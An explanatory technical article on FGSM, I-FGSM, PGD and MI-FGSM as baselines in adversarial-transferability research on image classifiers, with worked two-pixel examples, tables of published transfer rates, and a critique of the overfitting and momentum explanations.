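# PGD, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM as untargeted baselines in research on adversarial transferability

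## Transfer attacks and the job of a baseline

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For images, the change is small enough that a person still sees the same object. An image altered to fool one model often fools others too, including models whose workings the attacker has never seen. This property is called transferability, and transfer attacks exploit it. Researchers have published more than a hundred transfer attacks on image classifiers, and they usually compare a new one with a few older ones, chiefly PGD (projected gradient descent), MI-FGSM (the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method) and DI-FGSM (the diverse inputs iterative fast gradient sign method). All three build on a calculation from 2014 called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

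### The classifier and its loss

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs one score, called a logit, for each label it can assign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, has 1,000 labels. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability.

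The cross-entropy loss J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. To choose these adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these rates at once.

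### Surrogate, victim and the limit on the change

Computing that gradient requires the model's weights, which the owner of an online service rarely discloses. The attacker therefore computes gradients on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then tries the resulting image on a different model, the victim. A white-box result comes from testing the image on the surrogate itself, and a black-box result from testing it on a victim whose gradients the attack did not use. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use "black-box" more broadly to include some attacks that query the victim for its scores or labels, whereas a transfer attack has no contact with the victim until the image is ready.

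An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The terms are easy to confuse because some papers, including *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), call the model under attack the "target model" in both cases.

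Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the paper that introduced MI-FGSM, write the untargeted problem as follows, with x* for the altered image:

maximise J(x*, y) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression on the right is the L∞ limit. It requires the largest change to any pixel value to be at most ε, usually 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The limit does not add the changes up, so every value may change by the full ε at once.

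The formula uses the loss as a proxy for misclassification, and the loss can keep rising after the prediction has flipped. This suits a transfer attack, because an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the victim's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) note wide agreement that attacks that produce a confident error transfer better than those that look for the smallest change that causes an error.

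### FGSM: the best single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem approximately by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image. If δ is the change to the image, then

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The last term is a sum with one product per pixel value: the change to that value times its entry in the gradient. Because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can maximise each product separately, by moving the value up by ε where the gradient entry is positive and down by ε where it is negative. Only the signs of the gradient matter for the direction. This gives FGSM:

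x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

A two-pixel image can illustrate FGSM. Suppose a surrogate has two labels, cat and dog, with a cat logit of 0.03 times the first pixel and a dog logit of 0.04 times the second. The clean image is (120, 80) and shows a cat. The logits are 3.6 and 3.2, softmax gives cat a probability of 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss is (−0.012, +0.016), so brightening the first pixel would lower the loss and brightening the second would raise it. With ε at 16, FGSM subtracts 16 from the first pixel and adds 16 to the second, which gives (104, 96). The logits become 3.12 and 3.84, the probability of cat drops to 0.33, and the surrogate classifies the image as a dog. The linear estimate of the new loss was 0.96, but the true value is 1.12 because the loss curves. Still, no other change within the limit would have raised the loss more. As Goodfellow and colleagues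 point out, FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the kind of model used here. On a logistic regression model that they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range.

The two-pixel example needed fairly large weights for this. The main insight of the 2014 paper was that real images don't, because they have many more pixels. In a linear model with n pixel values and an average weight of size m, the step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though the largest change to any one of them stays the same. With 150,528 pixel values and an average weight a thousand times smaller than in the example, the same ε moves the gap between the logits by about 84 instead of 1.12.

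FGSM is far from exact on deep networks because they are not linear. Dong and colleagues used it to attack Inception v3, a convolutional network, and fooled that network on 72.3 percent of images. The same adversarial images fooled the related Inception v4 28.2 percent of the time. They attributed the shortfall on Inception v3, the surrogate, to FGSM's linearity assumption, which fails over a step as long as ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and reported that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in one linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The iterative attacks address this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient at each.

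### Why errors carry over

The altered image (104, 96) can be tested on two other classifiers, victims A and B, which both classify the clean image as a cat with a logit margin of 0.4. A's margin is 0.01x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 3.2, where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second pixels. On the altered image it falls to −0.56, so A misclassifies the image. B's margin is 8 − 0.05x₁ − 0.02x₂, which rises to 0.88, so B still classifies the image as a cat. A's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's, while B's weight on the first pixel has the opposite sign. Researchers disagree about how closely real networks resemble A, and in what respect.

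Goodfellow and colleagues thought the models resembled each other in their weights. On their account, networks trained on the same task all learn to approximate the same linear classifier, so changing an input in one direction can harm the performance of them all. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on two shallow models, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When the deep network and the shallow model both erred, the linear model gave the deep network's wrong label 84.6 percent of the time, and the non-linear model did so 54.3 percent of the time. These results fit the explanation, though the images were small handwritten digits.

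*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, using five networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted attacks transferred readily. In most pairings of surrogate and victim, a single gradient step on the surrogate cut the victim's accuracy to 25% or less, though the perturbations were larger than today's convention permits, with a root-mean-square size of about 23. Targeted attacks almost never made the victim predict the chosen label. The gradients of the five networks were almost orthogonal to one another, which is hard to reconcile with shared weights as the explanation for transfer.

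The five networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's prediction changes from one label to another, did line up. Liu and colleagues drew a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with the gradient of one network, VGG-16, as one axis and a random direction as the other, and marked where each network stopped giving the correct label. The regions of correct prediction had nearly the same outline, and all of them were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. A large enough step along VGG-16's gradient therefore made all five networks misclassify the photograph. VGG-16 alone also had a small hole inside its region, where tiny changes fool it but not the other four. The plot covers only one photograph, and Liu and colleagues claim only that it partially explains transfer. Later papers that repeat the explanation have tended to omit that caution.

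Demontis and colleagues returned to gradients and worked out what a transfer attack should gain. They applied the straight-line approximation to the victim's loss and inserted the change that is best for the surrogate. For a limit on the overall (L2) length of the change, the gain, as a share of what a white-box attack on the victim would achieve, equals the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. Under the L∞ limit the corresponding share is

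sign(∇ₓJ of surrogate) · ∇ₓJ of victim ÷ sum of the absolute entries of ∇ₓJ of victim

which comes to 1 for victim A and −0.43 for victim B. Alignment is only a relative measure, since a victim with small gradients loses little even to a perfectly aligned attack. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss surface would change if its owner retrained it on fresh data from the same source; an attack that settles on a quirk of one training run has nothing to carry over. In experiments on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, better-aligned pairs did transfer better, and simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates made the better attacks on average.

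These were small two-label models, so the finding does not overturn the near-right angles on ImageNet. The two results may still be compatible. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a magnitude of around 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle in a table but be far above chance, and a twentieth of a very large white-box gain can be enough to cross a decision boundary. Neither paper tested this explanation.

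Later work has not settled on one explanation either. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists seven, starting with similar boundaries and similar gradients. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the internal activations of many convolutional networks and could predict transfer rates from similarity for some attacks, but the results varied from one subset of the data to another. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) accepts that networks share boundaries and examines why transfer still often fails. Its example is a snake that two networks label identically, though one relies on the belly and the other on the head and tail. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticizes cosine similarity for counting every pixel as active, when networks built to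 resist attack respond to few of them.

### What a baseline is for

No theory predicts transfer rates, so researchers have to measure them, and the results depend heavily on how they do so. Dong and colleagues made images on Inception v3 with MI-FGSM and fooled Inception v4 with 48.8 percent of them. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DI-FGSM, reports 36.6 percent for MI-FGSM between the same two networks. The two groups used different step sizes and test images. If a new attack scored 40 percent, comparing it with either published figure would not show whether it was an improvement.

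A baseline is a known attack that the researcher runs again alongside the new one, with the same images, surrogate, victims, ε and number of iterations. If the two attacks differ in only one part, the difference in success rate comes from that part. The FGSM family suits this comparison because, as Xie and colleagues explain, switching off part of one attack turns it into another. MI-FGSM without momentum is I-FGSM, the plain iterative version of FGSM. DI-FGSM without random resizing and padding is also I-FGSM, and I-FGSM with a single iteration is FGSM.

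Wang and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and VGG-16 as victim, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5 percent of images and MI-FGSM on 57.9 percent, so momentum added 21 points. One-step FGSM, however, succeeded on 54.6 percent with the same pair, only 3 points less than MI-FGSM. Because the apparent gain depends so much on the baseline, the choice of baseline needs as much scrutiny as the new method.

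Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both offered their attacks, in nearly the same words, as benchmarks for testing models and defences. On this view, a defence that fails against MI-FGSM is weak. Researchers who design attacks have since adopted both methods as baselines to outperform and as foundations for new attacks. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues add most other kinds of attack to MI-FGSM by default, so a new loss function, for instance, is combined with momentum. When they re-evaluated published methods under common settings, they also found some that did not outperform the established baselines.

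## PGD and I-FGSM: repeated steps inside a fixed limit

I-FGSM and PGD replace FGSM's single long step with a series of short ones, computing a new gradient for each. They are far more effective than FGSM on the surrogate but often less effective on other models, and researchers still disagree about why.

### The update rule

Both attacks keep a working image, xₜ, where t counts the steps so far. Each iteration makes three calculations:

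g = ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)

z = xₜ + α · sign(g)

xₜ₊₁ = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, z))

Backpropagation at the working image gives the gradient g, with y still the true label. Taking the sign turns each entry of g into +1 or −1, or 0 in the rare case that the entry is zero. Each pixel value with a nonzero entry therefore moves by exactly α, the step size, no matter how strongly it affects the loss.

The last line brings the stepped image z back within bounds. The terms x − ε and x + ε enforce the L∞ limit, where x is the clean image. The images within this limit form a box around x, with one dimension per pixel value. Projection replaces an image outside the box with the nearest image inside it, which can be done by clipping each value separately. The terms 0 and 255 keep the result a valid image, so a value of 250 can rise by at most 5, however large ε is. Because the limits are always measured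 from the clean image, the total change to each value stays within ε however many steps the attack takes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) combines both kinds of clipping in this single formula.

The word "descent" in PGD is misleading, because the attack increases the loss. Optimisation methods conventionally minimise, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the repeated step as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". Minimising −J is the same as maximising J, which is why there is a plus sign before α. With a minus sign and the true label, the code would produce images that the surrogate classifies correctly with more confidence than before.

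### Where the two attacks differ

I-FGSM starts at the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced it as the "basic iterative method", changed each pixel value by 1 per step and ran 20 steps for ε = 16. A value could therefore move 20 from its starting point, so projection was needed to keep it within the limit. Transfer papers now usually set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, which Dong and colleagues describe as an alternative to clipping. With ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6, and ten steps in the same direction add up to exactly 16. The projection therefore never changes the image, although clipping to the range 0 to 255 still can.

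PGD usually starts at a random point in the box, found by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. The projection then matters even when α = ε/T, because a value that starts at +10 and rises by 16 would otherwise end at +26. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, regard PGD and I-FGSM as essentially the same except for the starting point.

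Researchers have also chosen very different step sizes and iteration counts. The last column of the table below gives the farthest a pixel value could move without projection, as a multiple of ε. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Source and attack | Images | ε | α | T | αT ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, I-FGSM | ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
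| Dong and colleagues, I-FGSM | ImageNet | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1 |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues, I-FGSM | ImageNet | 16 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD | MNIST (scale 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |

A value that starts at one edge of the box needs a ratio of 2 to reach the other edge. The usual transfer settings have a ratio of 1, so adding a random start to them leaves the attack with too few steps. Suppose the gradient pushes a value upward at every step. If the value started above its clean level, it reaches +ε and the projection holds it there. If it started below, it ends between 0 and +ε, at ε/2 on average. The average final change is therefore three quarters of ε, compared with the full ε from a clean start.

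Papers often use the two names interchangeably. Mądry and colleagues themselves call multi-step FGSM "essentially" PGD, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes I-FGSM as an attack that uses projected gradient descent. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) lists "Standard PGD" among its transfer baselines, and that name alone could mean either attack. Readers have to check the experimental settings or the code for the starting point, α, T and the number of restarts to find out which attack the researchers ran.

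### Two pixels, with and without a random start

The cat-and-dog surrogate from the FGSM example can also show where the projection acts. The clean image is (120, 80), and the gradient is always negative for the first pixel and positive for the second. With ε = 4, the first pixel must stay between 116 and 124 and the second between 76 and 84. The step size α is 2, and an arrow marks a projection.

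| Step | From the clean image | From a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (120, 80) | (121, 83) |
| 1 | (118, 82) | (119, 85) → (119, 84) |
| 2 | (116, 84) | (117, 86) → (117, 84) |
| 3 | (114, 86) → (116, 84) | (115, 86) → (116, 84) |

From the clean image, two steps reach the corner of the box without any projection, as they must when α = ε/T. A third step overshoots. From the random start, the first step already needs projection because the second pixel began close to its upper limit. The first pixel is still 1 short of its lower limit after two steps and reaches it on the third. The loss after two steps is 0.62, compared with 0.63 from the clean start. The surrogate still classifies the image as a cat in both runs because an ε of 4 is too small to change its prediction.

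FGSM would have reached (116, 84) in one step, because this surrogate's gradient signs never change. On a deep network, gradient signs can change between steps. If the second pixel's sign had flipped after the first step from the clean image, I-FGSM would have finished at (116, 80), with that pixel back at its clean value. When α = ε/T, a value uses the whole limit only if its gradient sign stays the same at every step. With ten steps of 1.6, a value that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 from its clean level, out of a possible 16.

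### PGD as a robustness test and as a transfer baseline

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to test and train networks that resist white-box attacks. Their method, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It depends on an attack that comes close to finding the worst image in the box. To test whether PGD comes close, they ran it on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starts each. The runs ended far apart in the box but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would find much better solutions, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand those attacks too.

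Random starts also let the tester restart the attack several times on an image and count a success if any run fools the network. On the robust MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2 percent under a single 40-step run and 90.4 percent with 20 restarts. Stronger standard tests of robustness now exist, notably AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two PGD variants with automatic step sizes.

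A transfer attacker cannot use restarts in this way, because learning which run fooled the victim would mean querying it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues say that researchers in the field keep to I-FGSM because transfer evaluations allow only one attempt per image. Neither PGD nor I-FGSM has any component designed to improve transfer, so both are useful as low reference points. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 30 transfer attacks, uses I-FGSM as the common framework and implements most other methods as changes to one part of it. In its ImageNet tests with ResNet-50 as surrogate, the later methods all improved on I-FGSM to some extent. Beating only PGD or I-FGSM is therefore a minimal result for a new transfer attack.

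### Strong on the surrogate, weak on the victim

How low this reference point can be is clear from the success rates that Dong and colleagues obtained with Inception v3 as surrogate and ε at 16:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM, T = 10 | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |

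I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image but transferred less well than FGSM to all three victims. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10, its transfer rates gradually fell.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, found that I-FGSM usually transfers better with fewer iterations. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, made adversarial examples from 10,000 images on VGG-16. I-FGSM's average success rate on the victim models was 36.1 percent at ten iterations and 51.6 percent at its best setting. The pattern may extend beyond images, since *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy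 Dilemma* (2026) reports that FGSM also transfers better than PGD between malware detectors.

I-FGSM sometimes transfers better than FGSM, including in some of the results of Dong and colleagues. They used each of four normally trained networks as the surrogate and tested the images on the other three. FGSM transferred better in ten of the twelve pairings, but I-FGSM did better from Inception v4 to Inception v3 (35.8 percent against 32.7) and from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 (37.8 against 32.6). They also attacked three of the networks at once by averaging their logits, and tested the images on the fourth. I-FGSM did better whichever network was held out. On Inception v3, for example, it succeeded on 72.1 percent of images and FGSM on 45.7 percent.

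### The overfitting account

Dong and colleagues explain the poor transfer by comparing an attack to the training of a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and success on other models to generalisation. In their view, FGSM underfits because its linear approximation is too crude. I-FGSM overfits because following the local gradient at every step leads it into small regions where only the surrogate misclassifies the image, like the hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's region of correct prediction. The results with three surrogates fit this explanation well, since an image that has to fool three networks cannot depend on a peculiarity of one.

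Dong and colleagues took the fall in transfer with more iterations as proof of overfitting, but overfitting was supposed to explain that fall. Smaller perturbations are another possible cause. When α = ε/T, increasing T shortens each step. Gradient signs that change between steps then leave many pixel values well short of their limits, as in the two-pixel example, which makes the perturbation smaller. In their discussion of momentum, Dong and colleagues themselves suggest that a perturbation with a larger L2 norm (its overall length) may transfer better.

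Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied step size and number of iterations separately, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At a fixed step size, transfer improved with more iterations, and I-FGSM eventually overtook FGSM before levelling off. At a fixed number of iterations, larger steps also improved transfer. They did not see the eventual decline that overfitting in the ordinary sense would cause. Transfer rates rose with the L2 norm of the perturbation, but size cannot be the only factor, because I-FGSM overtook FGSM even though FGSM moves every value by the full ε and so produces the largest perturbation the L∞ limit allows.

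Results from Mądry and colleagues also suggest that multi-step attacks do not always transfer worse than single-step ones. They attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with images made on a separately trained copy. Accuracy fell to 67.0 percent with FGSM and to 64.2 percent with seven-step PGD, so PGD transferred slightly better. Both attacks did little damage when the images were made on a copy with ordinary training.

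Setting α to ε/T therefore caused at least part of the decline that Dong and colleagues observed. Short steps may not explain all of it, because I-FGSM did better than FGSM against three surrogates with the same number of iterations. But gradients averaged over several networks may change sign less often, which would make the perturbation larger. None of these experiments measured whether I-FGSM's images land in regions where only the surrogate errs, so the central claim of the overfitting account remains unproved.

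*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) offers another explanation. It assumes that gradients near the clean image transfer better than those further away, where the inputs are unfamiliar to the surrogate. If so, larger early steps should help. Zhang, Yao and Wang tried four schedules with larger early steps, which changed I-FGSM's average transfer rate at ten iterations from 36.1 percent to between 35.7 and 38.4 percent. Their exponential schedule uses about 63 percent of ε on the first step, so later steps cannot reverse the sign of any value's change. The final perturbation therefore has the same signs as FGSM's, yet its transfer rate was only 37.8 percent. Early directions alone evidently do not make I-FGSM transfer well. The result would make more sense if the size of the changes also mattered.

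### Whether a random start helps transfer

There is little direct evidence on the random start. Tramèr and colleagues tested it with a one-step attack that lowers the loss for the surrogate's least likely label. The randomised version first moves the image by ε/2 in a random direction, then uses the remaining ε/2 for the gradient step. The random move strengthened the white-box attack on the surrogate, Inception v3, but slightly weakened transfer to Inception v4, where the error rate was 37.2 percent with the move and 39.2 percent without it. However, the move used up half the limit, a loss that a multi-step attack could recover in later steps.

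For multi-step attacks, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compared the two starts in a white-box test. Under seven-step PGD, the network's accuracy was 43.2 percent with a random start and 43.27 percent with a start at the clean image, which is practically no difference. The test did not measure transfer. A fair transfer test would run both versions with the same α and T, repeat the random one with several seeds, and keep αT at or above 2ε. With a smaller αT, the random version would fall short of the limit on many values, and a lower success rate could be due to too few steps rather than the random start.

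## MI-FGSM: adding momentum

MI-FGSM differs from I-FGSM only in the direction of each step. It uses the sign of a running sum of all the gradients so far, instead of the sign of the newest gradient alone. This requires no extra gradient computations, and Dong and colleagues found that it produced images that fooled other models roughly twice as often as I-FGSM's did.

### The algorithm

The attack starts at the clean image with a running sum g₀ of zero and a step size α of ε/T. Each iteration makes two calculations:

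gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) ÷ ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The L1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient each step keeps. When μ is 0, each step keeps none of it, and the attack becomes I-FGSM. The second line omits the L∞ projection, which code needs only if α is larger than ε/T.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes MI-FGSM as Polyak's heavy-ball method, a standard optimisation technique, with a sign function added. In that method, the running sum sets both the direction and the length of the step, so the steps grow while successive gradients agree. The sign function removes this acceleration. Each pixel value still moves by α per iteration, and past gradients influence only whether it moves up or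 down.

MI-FGSM normalises each gradient before adding it to the running total, because otherwise a large gradient would count for more than a small one. I-FGSM does not need this step, because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, which discards its size. Dong and colleagues noticed that the scale of the gradients varies between iterations. In the cat-and-dog surrogate, one cause is that the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the true label. That factor is 0.01 when the surrogate is 99 percent sure of the cat, and 0.99 once the attack has cut the probability to 1 percent. Without normalisation, a late gradient could weigh 99 times as much as an early one.

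Dong and colleagues used the L1 norm but say that any other norm would work. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute entries instead of their sum produces the same images, because it multiplies the running sum of gradients by a constant. Code that attacks several images at once has to compute a separate norm for each, or the weights of one image's gradients will depend on the other images in the batch.

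If n₁, n₂ and so on are the normalised gradients, the running sum after t iterations is

gₜ = nₜ + μ·nₜ₋₁ + μ²·nₜ₋₂ + … + μᵗ⁻¹·n₁

With μ at 0.5, by the tenth iteration the first gradient has only 1/512 the weight of the newest. With μ at 1, all gradients so far have equal weight in each step's sum, but earlier ones still have more influence overall, since the first gradient affects all T steps and the last affects only one. Although μ is called the "decay factor", values above 1 give older gradients more weight. At μ = 2, the first gradient has slightly more weight than all the later ones combined, which makes the attack more like FGSM.

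### Three gradients, two attacks

Suppose a two-pixel image produces the three gradients in the table below. The absolute values in each gradient add up to 1, so normalisation leaves the gradients unchanged. Both attacks use the same gradients in this example, although in practice they would follow different paths and compute different ones.

| Iteration | Gradient | I-FGSM step | Running sum, μ = 1 | MI-FGSM step |
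|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (+α, +α) | (0.5, 0.5) | (+α, +α) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.2) | (+α, −α) | (1.3, 0.3) | (+α, +α) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) | (1.9, 0.7) | (+α, +α) |
| Total change | | (3α, α) | | (3α, 3α) |

The two attacks differ only in how they change the second pixel. Its gradient entry turns negative in the second iteration, and I-FGSM immediately reverses the pixel's direction. In MI-FGSM, the −0.2 only reduces the running sum from 0.5 to 0.3, so the pixel keeps rising. The cosine between successive steps is 0 for I-FGSM and 1 for MI-FGSM. Both attacks stay within an L∞ limit of 3α, but the L2 norm of the change is about a third larger for MI-FGSM (4.24α) than for I-FGSM (3.16α).

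Normalisation keeps a single large gradient from dominating the running sum. If the second gradient in the same example were ten times larger, (8, −2), and the attack added it without normalising it, the second pixel's running sum would be −1.5 after two iterations and −1.1 after three. The pixel would therefore move down in both the second and third iterations and end α below its clean value.

Momentum can also keep a pixel moving in an outdated direction. If the entries for one pixel were 0.5, −0.2 and −0.2, I-FGSM would finish at −α and MI-FGSM at +3α, even though the two most recent entries were negative. Whether this helps depends on which gradients carry over to other models, which can only be determined by experiment.

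### Results from a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set that all seven of their models classified correctly. Four of the models had ordinary training. The other three had gone through ensemble adversarial training, the defence of Tramèr and colleagues, which adds adversarial images made on other networks to the training data. The settings were ε = 16, T = 10 and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as surrogate, the attacks caused these error rates:

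| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with 3 other models | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with 4 other models | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
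| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

MI-FGSM matched I-FGSM's success rate on the surrogate and more than doubled it on all three normally trained victims. Results were similar when the other three normally trained networks served as surrogates. MI-FGSM beat both older attacks in all 24 pairings of surrogate and victim, and more than doubled I-FGSM's rate in 20 of them.

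MI-FGSM remained weak against adversarially trained models. Where momentum doubled a success rate of 7 percent, the model still classified about 85 percent of the images correctly. With any single surrogate, it fooled the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 on fewer than 16 percent of images. Dong and colleagues call the attack ineffective against these models.

The comparison with I-FGSM also depends on the number of iterations. In the VGG-16 tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, MI-FGSM had an average transfer rate of 55.6 percent at the usual ten iterations, 19.5 points ahead of I-FGSM. With each attack at its best setting, MI-FGSM reached 56.7 percent and led by only 5.1 points. About three quarters of the apparent benefit of momentum therefore came from running I-FGSM at a setting that suits it badly. For a test on Google's image-recognition service, the researchers cut I-FGSM to two iterations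 and MI-FGSM to five. I-FGSM's last place among the gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues should be read with the same caution. MI-FGSM still has a practical advantage because its default settings lower its transfer rate by only about one point, and a transfer attacker cannot tune settings on the victim.

### Testing the parts of the attack

Dong and colleagues tested decay factors μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Transfer from Inception v3 to each normally trained victim rose until μ was near 1, then declined. This is plausible because a small μ brings the attack close to I-FGSM, while a large one lets the earliest gradients dominate the running sum. Zhang, Yao and Wang repeated the test with VGG-16 as surrogate and found that 1.0 and 1.2 worked best.

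When Dong and colleagues raised T from 1 to 10, MI-FGSM's transfer rates stayed high, while I-FGSM's fell. In another test they fixed α at 1 and raised ε from 1 to 40, so a larger ε also meant more iterations. Success against ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to ε for all three attacks, but it grew fastest for MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM could reach a given success rate with a less visible change.

They also measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations on Inception v3, averaged over the 1,000 images. It was higher for MI-FGSM, and they concluded that momentum stabilises the update direction. The higher similarity was close to inevitable because, with μ at 1, the running sums in the ninth and tenth iterations share nine terms, so their signs will mostly agree. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the updates as intended, but it does not explain why steadier updates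 should fool other models.

### Better directions or larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which follows from their overfitting account, is that a few opposing gradients are not enough to reverse a running sum, so it can carry the image out of what they call poor local maxima, the regions where only the surrogate misclassifies it. The second is that steadier steps cancel one another less, which gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm, as in the two-pixel example.

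Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation here either, because MI-FGSM transfers better than FGSM even though its perturbations are no larger. Its perturbations must therefore have better directions. But MI-FGSM's perturbations are larger than I-FGSM's, so its advantage over I-FGSM could come from size, direction or both.

To separate the two, an experimenter would have to give I-FGSM and MI-FGSM the same L2 norm as well as the same L∞ limit. One way is to run I-FGSM with larger steps and projection until its perturbation on each image has the same L2 norm as MI-FGSM's, then test both sets of images on the victims. Another is to set every positive value in the finished perturbations to +ε and every negative value to −ε, so that the two attacks differ only in their signs. If MI-FGSM's lead disappeared, size would be enough to explain it. If the lead remained, that would suggest that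 direction matters, though not necessarily because momentum escapes local maxima. Testing that explanation would take a separate experiment, such as adding a little random noise to the adversarial images and counting how often the surrogate recovers the true label. It should do so more often for images in small, isolated regions.

The paper's appendix also reports results under an L2 limit, but there too the attack without momentum may have made smaller changes. In this version, each step has a fixed L2 length of ε/T and follows the running sum itself instead of its sign. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, the attack succeeded on 67.6 percent of images with momentum and 39.9 percent without. An equal limit does not guarantee changes of equal size, because ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε only if they all point the same way. If the steps are at right angles to one another, they end 0.32ε from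 the start.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, also object that the original MI-FGSM and a plain multi-step attack cannot be compared directly, because their perturbations differ in size. They propose a third explanation, based on interactions between pixels. Two altered pixels interact positively if together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as when several pixels form an edge that the network recognises only as a whole. On this view, strong interactions are a sign of overfitting to the surrogate. In tests between ResNets and DenseNets, with every attack stopped at the same L2 norm, perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better. However, these tests varied how heavily the attack penalised perturbation size, not whether it used momentum.

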